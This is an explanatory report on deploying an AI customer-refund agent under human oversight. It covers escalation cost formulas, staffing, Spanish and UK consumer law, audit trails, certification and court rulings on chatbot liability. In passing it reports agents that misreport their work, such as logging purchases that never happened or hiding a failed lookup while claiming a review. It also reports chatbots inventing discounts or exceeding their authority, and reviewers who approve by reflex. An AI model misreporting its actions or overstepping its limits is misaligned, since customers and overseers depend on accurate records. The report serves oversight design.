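| Low confidence | The order record contradicts the customer's account | The agent is confident and wrong |
| Repeated failure | The customer makes a second contact about the same refund | The count restarts with each new chat |

Software can enforce the value limit and the button exactly. Vulnerability is harder to identify because the model has to interpret what a customer writes. The retailer can make this somewhat easier by accepting what customers say about themselves, so that they don't have to convince the agent. Spanish law similarly presumes that a customer is vulnerable if she indicates that she is.

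CX Today suggests starting routine questions with AI and sending disputes, exceptions and complaints to a person. Applied literally, this rule would send nearly every refund request to staff, because even reporting a cracked kettle counts as a complaint. The retailer needs narrower categories for handover, such as injury, suspected fraud and threats of legal action.

Adding escalation triggers does not always make a service safer. Safin and Balta warn that escalation that is too frequent or too vague makes the service worse and erodes trust. Escalating too often also fills the queue with simple cases, so a customer reporting a dangerous kettle has to wait behind people asking where their parcels are.

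### When a person costs less than a mistake

For ordinary cases, the retailer can derive a trigger from costs. Suppose an employee costs $6 per case and always decides correctly, while the agent costs almost nothing to run but each of its errors costs $80. If the agent has a probability q of being wrong about this case, letting it decide has an expected cost of $80 × q. The retailer should hand the case over when:

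80q > 6, or q > 6/80 = 7.5%

Employees make mistakes too, and agents are not free. If the employee costs h and errs with probability r, the agent costs a, and an error costs E, then the retailer should hand over when a + qE > h + rE. This gives:

q > r + (h − a)/E

If employees have a 2% error rate and the agent costs $0.50, the threshold rises from 7.5% to about 8.9%. Escalation is less worthwhile when employees are less reliable or more expensive, and more worthwhile when errors cost more.

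The simple version gives a different threshold for each of the three invented request types used earlier to show the cost of mistakes:

| Request | Cost of an error | Hand over when the chance of error exceeds | Agent's average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track a parcel | $2 | Never, since a person costs more than the error | 2% |
| Refund an item | $38 | 16% | 10% |
| Change a delivery address | $100 | 6% | 20% |

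The agent should keep parcel tracking and hand over address changes to human staff, except for changes it can identify as low-risk. The average refund is safe enough to leave with the agent, but some refunds will have an error risk well above 16%.

#### The need for good confidence estimates

To find those refunds, the retailer needs an estimate of q for each case, which usually comes from the agent's own confidence. In the $80 example, an agent that reports a 5% chance of error when the true chance is 12% will keep the case. The expected loss is then $9.60, when a person would have cost $6. An agent that reports 12% when the true chance is 3% will hand the case over, and the retailer will spend $6 to avoid an expected loss of $2.40.

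The agent's confidence must therefore be well calibrated, so that when it estimates a 5% chance of error, it is wrong in about 5% of cases. Its confidence must also vary with the difficulty of the case. Suppose the agent decides 1,000 cases, of which 900 have a 1% chance of error and 100 have a 41% chance, for an average of 5%. An agent that reports 5% every time is perfectly calibrated, but it never escalates, and its errors cost about $4,000. An agent that identifies the 100 difficult cases hands them over for $600, and its errors on the rest cost about $720.

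The tests on τ-bench indicated that even accurate agents can be poor at telling their successes from their failures. The retailer should therefore rely mainly on fixed triggers until it has checked its agent's confidence against audited cases, including cases the agent did not escalate.

#### Harms without a price

The rule also depends on what the retailer counts as a cost. E should include the customer's losses, or the agent will never have a reason to escalate a refusal.

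Some harms don't fit into the formula. No reasonable figure for E describes the damage if the agent gives a customer's new address to a violent former partner, or tells someone to keep using a kettle that gives electric shocks. The formula also adds up costs across customers, so it could accept a service that works well for most people but regularly fails those who write in a second language. For these cases, the retailer needs fixed rules that apply however confident the agent is and however much the employee costs.

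### What the employee needs to receive

A transfer is of little use if the customer has to begin again. Suppose the agent has approved a $38 refund for the cracked kettle, the payment is in its one-day hold, and the customer then mentions that the kettle burned her hand. The employee needs three kinds of information:

- **History:** what the customer asked for, what she said about the injury, and what the agent told her or promised her
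- **Actions taken:** the records the agent checked and the refund it requested, with a note that the payment is still pending
- **Reason:** the trigger for the handover, in this case a possible injury

Without the second item, the employee might pay the refund again. Without the third, he might see that the agent approved a refund and close the case. The reason should be specific, since "customer needs help" would describe every case in the queue.

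The list of actions should come from the software's log, not the model's memory. The agent in Fortune's trial recorded items as bought when they weren't, and a refund agent could report a payment that never went through. The handover should also separate facts the retailer has verified from what the customer has claimed, such as that a manager has already approved $400.

The employee must also have the authority to decide the case. If he can only read out the same returns policy, the retailer hasn't escalated the case.

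### Why staffing is a condition for promotion

Retailers that test an agent before promoting it usually assume that someone will answer its requests for help. Andon Labs' slow response to its own agent showed that this assumption can be wrong.

The retailer can't plan for this from averages alone. Suppose the agent hands over 60 cases an hour and each takes ten minutes. That is ten hours of work every hour, so ten employees would have no spare time and the queue would keep growing. A standard queueing model, which assumes that cases arrive at random and nobody gives up, gives these results:

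| Employees | Handovers per hour | Customers who reach a person within three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60 | 75% |
| 15 | 60 | 98% |
| 15 | 78 | 73% |

The last row shows the effect of a 30% increase, which could result from a faulty batch of kettles or an update that lowers the agent's confidence. An agent that works as designed and sends difficult cases to people can therefore still leave a quarter of those customers waiting more than three minutes.

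Before the Limited action stage, the retailer should set a target for waiting times and check that its staff can meet it at a busy time of year, even if there are more handovers than expected. If they can't, it should delay promoting the agent or open it to fewer customers. The retailer also needs these employees in reserve in case it has to demote the agent.

CBA's experience suggests that job cuts should come much later than the agent's promotion, if at all. The retailer can restore an old permission in minutes, but replacing experienced staff takes much longer. It would be safer to wait until the number of cases reaching staff has stayed low for several months, including a busy season, and then let the team shrink as people leave. This delays the savings, which is a cost if the agent turns out to be as good as the company hoped.

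### The legal right to reach a person

Spanish law requires many companies to offer customers access to a person. Law 10/2025, which Clifford Chance's *Customer service under consumer protection law* (2026) calls the Customer Service Act, came into force on December 28, 2025. According to the Spanish law firm Monlex (2026), companies have until December 28, 2026 to adapt their services.

The official gazette publishes the full text, BOE's *Ley 10/2025* (2025). The law covers companies that sell to consumers in Spain, wherever they are based, if they or their group have at least 250 workers, annual turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. It also covers basic services such as energy, water and passenger transport whatever the company's size. Financial companies follow their own sector's rules first, and the law fills the gaps. Its main requirements for automated service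 are:

- A company may not use a bot as its only form of customer service.
- A customer talking to a bot must be able to ask for a person at any point, from the start of the conversation.
- On average, 95% of these requests must reach a person within three minutes.
- A customer who is dissatisfied with that person can ask for a supervisor, who must respond during the same contact or, if a transfer would take more than three minutes, on the same working day.
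- The company may not end a contact because the wait has been long.

The law also requires an annual evaluation of these standards and an audit by an accredited firm, which companies must publish. Publishing the audit is useful because Klarna and CBA both made claims about their service that outsiders could not check. Companies may not send satisfaction surveys before resolving the customer's problem, which makes it harder to report a pleasant but useless conversation as a success.

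The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation provides a narrower right. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it allows such decisions under a contract or with the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Refusing someone credit may qualify, but refusing a $38 refund probably would not.

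#### Whether the right slows useful automation

The main argument against such rights is cost. Some customers will ask for a person out of habit, even when the agent could help them faster. If 2,000 of the retailer's 10,000 daily customers do so at $6 each, the retailer pays $12,000 a day. That gives it less reason to invest in a better agent and may raise its prices. The Spanish law also ties service hours to the hours when customers can buy, so an online shop that takes orders all night would seem to need staff all night, perhaps for only a few requests.

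The law still allows automation, and its preamble expressly permits companies to use AI. Customers who quickly get what they need have little reason to ask for a person, so the right to reach one should cost a company less if its agent is good. The right also stops companies from raising containment by making staff hard to find. The retailer should find the share of customers who ask for a person useful, since an increase after it promotes the agent may be an early sign that something has gone wrong.

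The right to a person is easier to defend than the three-minute standard. Many customers who call at night might accept a call back the next morning, which would cost much less than keeping operators on duty, but the law defines personal service as a person answering in real time. Three minutes is reasonable for an urgent problem, such as a stolen account, but probably stricter than most customers need for a cracked kettle. In that case, the retailer might do more good by spending the money on employees with the authority to settle the claim.

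## CAGE-1, Agent Reliability Profiles and the audit trail

A retailer that promotes its refund agent may, like Klarna and Commonwealth Bank, face doubts about its automated service from customers, insurers or its own managers, and it will need records to answer them. Two 2026 proposals, CAGE-1 and the Agent Reliability Profile, make such records part of the decision to deploy an agent.

### Proof before an action takes effect

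*CAGE-1* (Sure, July 2026), an independent technical report, sets out five readiness levels for agents inside companies. The last column matches them to the refund agent.

| Readiness level | What the agent may do | Oversight and evidence | Closest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Experimental | Work in a sandbox, with no sensitive data and no tools that change anything | No production access | Test |
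| 1, Assisted | Find and summarise approved information | People carry out every action | None |
| 2, Supervised | Prepare actions | A person approves each action first | Draft |
| 3, Controlled | Carry out limited actions | Defined limits, monitoring and evidence | Answer, Limited action |
| 4, Assured | Carry out approved workflows | Continuous monitoring, safe failure, receipts, replay and periodic review | Broad action |

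The Answer stage belongs at Level 3, even though the agent issues no refunds at that stage, because Sure counts a message to a customer as an action with consequences.

A company also scores the agent from 0 to 4 on twelve dimensions, including authority, tool safety and behaviour when something fails. A score of 3 means software enforces the control, and a score of 4 means the company can also monitor the control, produce evidence of it and replay it. The company has to decide which dimensions are high-risk, and those should score at least 3 before the agent goes into production.

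The most distinctive requirement, which Sure calls Prebind Assurance, is that the company must be able to prove that an action met its conditions before the action took effect. In Sure's main example, an employee asks a finance agent to pay a supplier $75,000, but payments above $50,000 need extra approval. The agent prepares the payment, and the software holds it, then writes a receipt containing the employee's identity and role, the policy version, the condition that failed, the tool, a fingerprint of the request, the decision and the time.

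The receipt also has an identifier that lets someone replay the decision, for example to check that the same request goes through once a finance approver has agreed. The retailer could test its $50 cap with a $60 refund, which the software should hold until an employee approves it. The retailer should also replay the request with an approval for a different order, which should still fail. These replays repeat only the software's decision on a saved request. Replaying the whole conversation would be less informative, because the model might make a different request.

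A receipt proves only that the software allowed a refund. If the agent pays $38 for a kettle that was never broken, the payment is under the cap and its receipt will be valid, even though the refund was wrong.

Sure reports no trial of the framework. The scores in the payment example, where tool safety rises from 1 to 4 once the controls are in place, are illustrative.

### A claim with four limits

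Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard document for each agent that a bank or similar company deploys. Hsu is a former acting head of a US banking regulator, and several of his co-authors work with MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks. The document, called a profile, claims that the agent works reliably within limits on four axes:

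- **Autonomy tier:** how much the agent does alone, and who or what takes over when it can't continue
- **Operational design domain:** the setting, including the task, data, customers, country and cost of failure
- **Action class:** which of twelve kinds of action the agent may and may not take, ordered roughly by how hard they are to undo
- **Control envelope:** the safeguards around the agent, chosen from a catalogue of 55

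For the refund agent's Limited action stage, the claim might cover refund requests from customers in one country. The agent could read orders, send replies and pay refunds of up to $50 after a one-day hold, but could not change accounts. Because the claim covers only those customers, offering the agent to customers in a second country would fall outside it.

The autonomy axis has five tiers and a status for agents that don't qualify for any of them:

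| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the task | Nobody needs to |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person |
| T2 | Carries out a task with several steps, while a person approves every material action | The person |
| T3 | Handles the whole task within its limits and asks for help when unsure or when it meets a defined hazard | A person, after a handover |
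| T4 | Acts within its limits with no approval at the time | Software, which moves to a tested safe state and notifies a person |
| U, unprofiled | Acts with unspecified limits or no specified fallback | Unspecified |

A company that finds an unprofiled agent must fix it, suspend it or formally accept a high risk. This default is useful because an unassessed agent would otherwise look no worse than one that passed.

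The evidence behind a profile also has levels. At Level 1, the company compiles the profile from its own documents and settings. At Level 2 it tests the agent, and at Level 3 a qualified outsider runs the tests. The headline level is the lowest level among the four axes, so a profile with an untested claim about autonomy gets no higher than Level 1, even if its safeguards were independently tested. A failed safety condition blocks the profile however good the average results are. In both worked examples, the profile expires after a month, or sooner if the model, tools or safeguards change materially.

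Nobody has yet reported using a profile on a real agent. Hsu and colleagues call their paper a working draft, and they plan first to test whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words. They expect the approach to work outside finance if experts in each field define the settings.

### When approval becomes a reflex

Hsu and colleagues rate an agent by how employees actually review its proposed actions. An agent qualifies for T2 only if the approval log shows that reviewers take time over proposals, sometimes edit them and sometimes reject them. If reviewers consistently accept by reflex, the agent is rated T3, whatever the software's settings are, because their approval is not a real check. Many companies would still call such an agent supervised because an employee has to click "approve".

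Even T3 may be too favorable a status, because a T3 agent can detect when it needs help, whereas an agent designed for constant supervision may have no triggers for requesting it. If its supervisors have stopped monitoring it, the agent has no working fallback, and U is arguably the more accurate status.

A company can look for reflexive approval in several ways, and each has a weakness.

Approval times are the easiest data to collect. If an employee needs at least 20 seconds to compare a claim with an order, a log full of three-second approvals is strong evidence that they are approving claims by reflex. Long times are harder to interpret, because the employee may have been doing something else.

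Edit and rejection rates, which Singapore's framework also tells companies to monitor, depend on the agent's quality. Suppose an employee approves 200 refunds in a row. If the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, an employee who catches every mistake would have only a 2% chance of finding nothing to reject (0.98^200). If the agent gets 0.5% wrong, the chance is 37%. An unbroken run of approvals is therefore suspicious only if the agent makes mistakes fairly often, and the retailer may not know its error rate.

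Planted errors, which Weber and Taneja also recommend, avoid this problem because the retailer knows the right answer. They still give only an estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 86%. The planted errors should also resemble real ones, since a reviewer who spots a $9,000 refund for a kettle may still miss a refund sent to the wrong card.

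The timing of planted errors matters too, because testers in Anthropic's study of a coding agent refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. A retailer that plants errors only at the start of a shift would overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. Hsu and colleagues cite research going back to 1983 that found a similar decline among people who monitor machines that usually work well. This complicates graduated deployment, because reviewers have less reason to pay attention as the agent improves.

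Hsu and colleagues suggest forcing reviewers to engage when a proposal meets a defined hazard. They also argue that a well-designed T4 agent may be safer than a T3 agent that depends on an inattentive person. The retailer could apply this by dropping approval for small refunds, relying on the cap, the hold and the daily ceiling instead, and saving its employees' attention for large claims. Even reflexive approval stops a few errors, as it did in Anthropic's study, but a retailer that believes someone is checking may set its other limits too loosely.

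The rule needs field testing before anyone can apply it consistently, because Hsu and colleagues give no approval time or rejection rate at which T2 becomes T3. They also rightly want protections for workers, since employees who expect punishment for missing a planted error may reject valid claims to be safe.

### The record of one disputed refund

Approval logs are only one part of an audit trail, a protected record from which a third party can reconstruct what the agent saw, did and was permitted to do. Suppose a customer claims that two $38 kettles arrived cracked. The agent promises her $76, but she receives only $38 and complains. A useful record would contain these entries:

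| Part of the record | Entry | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | November 3, 10:02: both kettles are cracked; one photo attached | What she claimed |
| Policy version | Version 14: 30 days from delivery, with a photo of each damaged item | Which rules applied that day |
| Model and prompt version | The exact model release; instructions, version 31 | Whether a recent change caused the error |
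| Data read | Two kettles at $38 each, delivered October 28 | Whether the agent had the right facts |
| Tool call | 10:03: refund request for $76 | What the agent tried to do |
| Permission | Refunds up to $50; request held for an employee | Whether the cap worked |
| Approval | 10:05: an employee cuts the refund to $38 after 90 seconds, citing the single photo | Who decided, and whether they looked |
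| Result | $38 paid November 4; the agent's 10:03 message promised $76 | What she was told and what she received |

The record shows that the cap worked and that the employee followed the policy. The agent made two mistakes. It asked for $76 without a second photo, and it announced the refund while the request was still waiting for approval. The retailer can prevent the second mistake by having its software send the confirmation only after the payment clears. Without the record, the retailer might have blamed the employee or the payment system. If the customer takes the promise to a tribunal, the tribunal can use the same entries to establish what happened.

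The permission entry needs two timestamps, because permissions can change while a refund is waiting. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) numbers each version of an agent's authority. If a queued action carries number 41 and the current number is 42, the software rejects it and requires a new authorisation. The retailer's payment software could make the same check at the end of the one-day hold, so a refund requested on Monday would not go out automatically on Tuesday if the agent had lost its refund permission overnight. Shajari has tested the method only in simulated trading.

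#### Tamper evidence

A record is weak evidence if the retailer could have edited it after the complaint. One remedy is to include in each log entry a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short code that software calculates from data, and changing even one digit of the data produces a different code. If someone later changes $38 to $76, the altered entry will no longer match the hash stored in the next one.

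An insider who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash. The retailer can guard against this by sending the latest hash every day to an outside party, such as its auditor. Nobody can then rewrite the earlier entries without creating a mismatch with the outside copy. The hashes don't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything, so an auditor should also compare the log with the payment provider's records.

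#### Retention and data minimisation

The retailer needs to keep the record for at least as long as someone might dispute the refund. In England, a customer generally has six years to sue over a contract. But a complete record may contain her address, a photo of her kitchen and a remark about a bereavement, and the GDPR requires companies to hold only the personal data they need, for no longer than they need it. A replay works best with everything the agent read, so the retailer has a reason to keep more than it should.

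The retailer can manage the conflict by keeping different parts of the record for different periods. It might delete the full conversation after a year and keep the amounts, versions, permissions and decisions for six years, while suspending deletion for any case already in dispute. It can also save only the fields of the customer's profile that the agent read. However, a dispute in the third year may depend on the exact words of a deleted message.

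Deletion also has to leave the chain of hashes intact. The retailer can store messages separately and put only their hashes in the log. It should add a random value to each message before calculating the hash, and delete that value along with the message. Otherwise, someone could recover a short entry such as a postcode by hashing every possible postcode until one matched.

### Why the agent's own account is not enough

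An agent's summary of what it did may be wrong, like the purchase records in Fortune's trial, or may leave out the facts that matter most. Those risks remain even though asking the agent for a summary and saving it would be easier, and the summaries are fluent and take an employee only seconds to read.

For example, a refund agent might try to check a delivery with the courier, get an error, approve the claim anyway and report that it had reviewed the case. Its summary would not mention the error, but the software's log would contain the failed lookup.

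A model's written reasoning has a similar weakness, since it may not match the steps that produced the action. In its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) recommends treating such reasoning as an "unverified explanation". AIUC would rely on much the same entries as those in the kettle record: inputs and outputs, tool calls, permissions, approvals and results. It adds that storing the reasoning can create privacy and security risks.

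### Outside tests and insurance

Even a good log is a company's own record of its conduct. In 2025, AIUC launched AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents that provides an outside check. One of AIUC's founders argued for outside testing in Fortune (2025), saying that independent bodies, not Toyota, crash-test cars.

ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, has published a detailed account of the AIUC-1 certification process. According to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, the standard has 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them mandatory. A company identifies gaps in its safeguards and fixes them, AIUC attacks the live system, and an accredited auditor reviews the evidence. This usually takes four to eight weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, with new technical tests every quarter.

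ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. Limebear doesn't give the number of failures. Even if there were none and the tests were independent, the true failure rate in an average category could be as high as 0.7%. A retailer should therefore ask for the results by category as well as the certificate.

Other certified companies include Intercom, which sells customer-service agents, and UiPath, which sells automation software and whose certification IT Brief UK reports.

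AIUC illustrates its controls with an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The company would have to show the agent's permitted tools, transaction limits and tool-call records. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. Human approval is a supplementary control in this example. The company, not the tester, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Certification can also lead to insurance. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* describes a policy that covers the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. Other insurers are entering the market. Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, reports on cover for smaller businesses against events outside standard cyber and liability policies. Insurance helps a retailer survive a costly failure, but it doesn't make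 the failure less likely or help a customer who was wrongly denied a $38 claim. It would be relevant to promoting an agent if the insurer charged more for a higher refund cap, because the increase would be an outside estimate of the added risk.

#### How independent the certificate is

The strongest criticism concerns AIUC's multiple roles. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. It also accredits the auditors, whom the certified companies choose. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, took payment from the companies they rated. Schellman, an auditing firm that acts only as an assessor, describes another overlap, in which AIUC helps a company fix its gaps and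 then tests the result.

AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit their own insurance business, so lax testing would cost them money. This is a reasonable argument, since an ordinary auditor lacks that incentive, but the strength of the incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. A company that earned most of its income from fees and commissions while another insurer paid the claims would have much less reason to be strict.

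The scope of a certificate may matter even more to a retailer. Zeltser notes that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit. ElevenLabs tells companies building on its platform that they start with up to 75% of the requirements met, which leaves at least a quarter to them. If the retailer adds its own refund tool to a certified product, the vendor's tests may not have covered that tool. Hsu and colleagues likewise accept a vendor's certificate as evidence in their profiles but don't let it set a deployment's rating.

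Quarterly tests also leave long gaps. At 100,000 conversations a month, the retailer's agent would handle 300,000 between tests, and its instructions might change several times. An AIUC-1 certificate is a good reason to shortlist a vendor, but the retailer should still test its own configuration before promoting the agent to each new stage.

### Whether people can keep up with agents

Some executives doubt that human supervision has much of a future. Paul Fipps, a president at the business software company ServiceNow, told a conference in autumn 2026 that some clients "can't rely on humans" to keep agents in check (Burleigh, 2026, *Top ServiceNow exec on clients delivering ‘life-changing’ results with AI agents*). ServiceNow markets itself as a "control tower" for AI, so it benefits if companies agree with him. But the evidence on reflexive approval supports him on one point, that people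 are poor at checking a long stream of mostly correct actions.

Software can enforce a refund cap on every payment without tiring, but a person still has to choose the cap. Sure argues for using human judgement where it matters most: a company can automate some actions, require one or two approvals for others, and never delegate the rest. Employees can also audit samples at their own pace, which is more realistic than approving a thousand refunds as they arrive.

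*AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount* (Kobie, 2026) reports that ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, predicts 2.5 agents for every person and still wants a kill switch. If someone has to notice a problem before using the switch, that may be too slow for an agent that pays refunds all night. The retailer can set its software to stop payments when they reach the daily ceiling, and require a person to examine the log before payments start again.

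## Moffatt v. Air Canada and responsibility for the agent

A daily ceiling can stop an agent's payments, but it doesn't compensate a customer the agent has already misled. The best-known ruling on who has to pay is Moffatt v. Air Canada, a dispute over two plane tickets decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerns a chatbot's answer about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about these fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page stating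 that the airline would not consider requests made after travel.

Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. No evidence suggests the employee mentioned the rule about late requests. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets for a total of C$1,640.36, applied for the reduction within a week, and exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023, an employee admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but Air Canada still refused the refund.

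A year later, the tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages should have been C$670.88 on the decision's own figures, because two of its calculations are each off by C$10.

### The five elements

Moffatt had no lawyer and didn't name a legal ground. The tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements.

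| What Moffatt had to prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed a duty of care | It did, because it was selling a service to a consumer |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own page |
| Air Canada was negligent | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | A customer has no reason to know which part of a website is accurate |
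| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare |

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

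The tribunal's reasoning is thinnest on negligence. A wrong answer doesn't prove that a company was careless, since even a careful company's agent will make some mistakes. But Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about what kind of chatbot it used, so the tribunal had no evidence of care to weigh. A retailer that had kept its test results and audits could at least have argued that it had taken care.

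The airline failed to supply two other pieces of evidence. It relied on terms in its tariff, the contract with its passengers, without producing them, so it could not prove a contractual defence. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email discussion among law academics, Low wondered whether those terms would have held against a consumer anyway. Air Canada also gave no figure for the bereavement fare, although it was best placed to know it. The tribunal inferred that the real figure would not have helped the airline, and accepted the C$380 that Moffatt remembered from the phone call. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and an audit trail would have given the airline a record at least as good.

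### How far the ruling reaches

The tribunal decided the case on written submissions, and its decisions don't bind other courts or tribunals. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

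A German court has since reached a similar result with much fuller reasoning. In April 2025, someone asked the chatbot of Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company, whether its two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes and offered an appointment. Both men are doctors, but neither has that qualification. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued, and in May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected three defences:

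- **The chatbot worked autonomously.** The court replied that the company set the limits within which the chatbot worked. The company had proved its control by switching the chatbot off after a warning letter and then quickly correcting it.
- **An outside developer had built the chatbot and trained it only on accurate material.** The company had to answer for its contractor. Accurate source material had not prevented a false answer.
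- **Users know that chatbots make mistakes.** The court found no evidence of this, and observed that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted the answers.

The claim didn't require proof of negligence, but the court said the company would also have lost under a duty of care. Patients were bound to ask about qualifications, so the company should have checked those answers before launch. For the refund agent, the equivalent questions would be about deadlines, faulty goods and who pays for return postage. The retailer should be able to show that it tested these before the Answer stage. The court did not decide whether a company is also responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a slanted question.

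The ruling is not final. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) interprets the two cases as signs that courts may in effect hold companies strictly liable for what their chatbots tell customers, which would make proof of careful testing less useful as a defence. It had identified no similar US decision by June 2026.

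Not every false answer leads to liability. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a user's claim against the developer of a general-purpose chatbot that had given a wrong campus address and promised to pay ¥100,000 if it was mistaken. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), the developer had used common methods to improve accuracy and warned users about errors. A retailer would struggle to use the same defence because its agent answers questions about the retailer's own rules.

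### Agents that make deals and change accounts

All three disputes concerned a false statement by a chatbot. There appears to be no published ruling yet on a company whose own agent made a bad contract, paid a wrong refund or changed an account. Two incidents from 2026 come close, but neither reached a court.

In the first, a BMW dealership in Toronto used an agent called Quinn to text a customer who wanted to sell his car back. Quinn offered him C$27,162.79 and booked an appointment to complete the sale. An employee later withdrew the offer, explaining that Quinn had confused the customer's remaining loan with the purchase price (Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026)). The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay 5000 Extra for Used X3* reports that the dealership reinstated the offer after CBC News contacted it. The dispute was therefore settled by publicity, and no one decided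 whether the offer was binding.

The second incident is known only from an anonymous Reddit post. A business's chat assistant invented an 80% discount, and a customer used it to place an order worth more than £8,000. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* analyses the incident by distinguishing actual authority, what a business has allowed its agent to do, from apparent authority, what the business has led customers to believe the agent may do.

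If the refund agent promises a customer $400 despite its $50 cap, the retailer may owe the money even though the cap blocks the payment. The agent has no actual authority to promise that much, but it may have apparent authority if the retailer presents it as the place to settle claims. A clear notice that staff decide anything above $50 would weaken the customer's argument, as would evidence that she knew the offer was a mistake.

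Account changes raise a different problem because the customer may not have relied on any statement. If a thief persuades the agent to change the email address on a customer's account, negligent misrepresentation would be a poor fit, and the customer would need another ground, such as breach of contract or data protection law. *Moffatt* is therefore better evidence about the Answer stage than about the two stages after it.

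The most important appeal ruling on an agent that takes actions involves an agent working for the customer. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose agent shops on Amazon's site for its users. In August 2026, a US appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed, because it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). Ballard Spahr (2026) quotes the court's description of the agent as "a tool, not a person". The case concerns computer-access law, and the court relied partly on how Perplexity's software routed information through the user's device. The ruling does not establish who pays when a retailer's agent harms a customer, but it fits the pattern of attributing an agent's actions to whoever put it to work.

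### The UK guidance and a late return

The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on March 9, 2026. The guidance tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. It says they should train the agent to respect consumer law, test it before deployment, monitor it and correct any problem quickly. Quick correction is especially important if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers.

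The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but the laws behind it are. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher, without going to court first. A retailer with a turnover of £200 million could be fined up to £20 million, and one with a turnover of £1 million up to £300,000. The business may also have to compensate its customers.

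One of the authority's examples is an agent that processes refunds. The business has to consider rights for faulty goods under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, rights to cancel under regulations from 2013, and any more generous terms of its own. Suppose the fictional retailer sells kettles online in the UK and lets customers return unused goods for 45 days. The correct decision depends on both the reason and the date:

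| Days since delivery | Customer changed her mind | Kettle arrived cracked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Refund under the 2013 regulations | Refund under the 2015 Act |
| 20 | Refund under the retailer's 45-day policy | Refund under the 2015 Act |
| 60 | No refund | Repair or replacement, then a refund or price reduction if that fails |

An agent that learned only the 45-day policy would get the first two rows right. But on day 60 it would refuse the customer with the cracked kettle, who still has a legal claim. An agent that learned only the statutory rules would wrongly refuse the customer who changed her mind on day 20. The retailer needs test cases for every cell, and more for the days on either side of each deadline. The amounts can differ too, since a customer who changes her mind may have to pay the return postage.

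The authority also expects someone with suitable experience to review the agent's conversations regularly. The reviewer should check that the agent's decisions account for the reason for each request and apply the right time limit and amount. If the agent sometimes ignores the extended returns policy, the business should quickly refine the agent's prompts and workflows.

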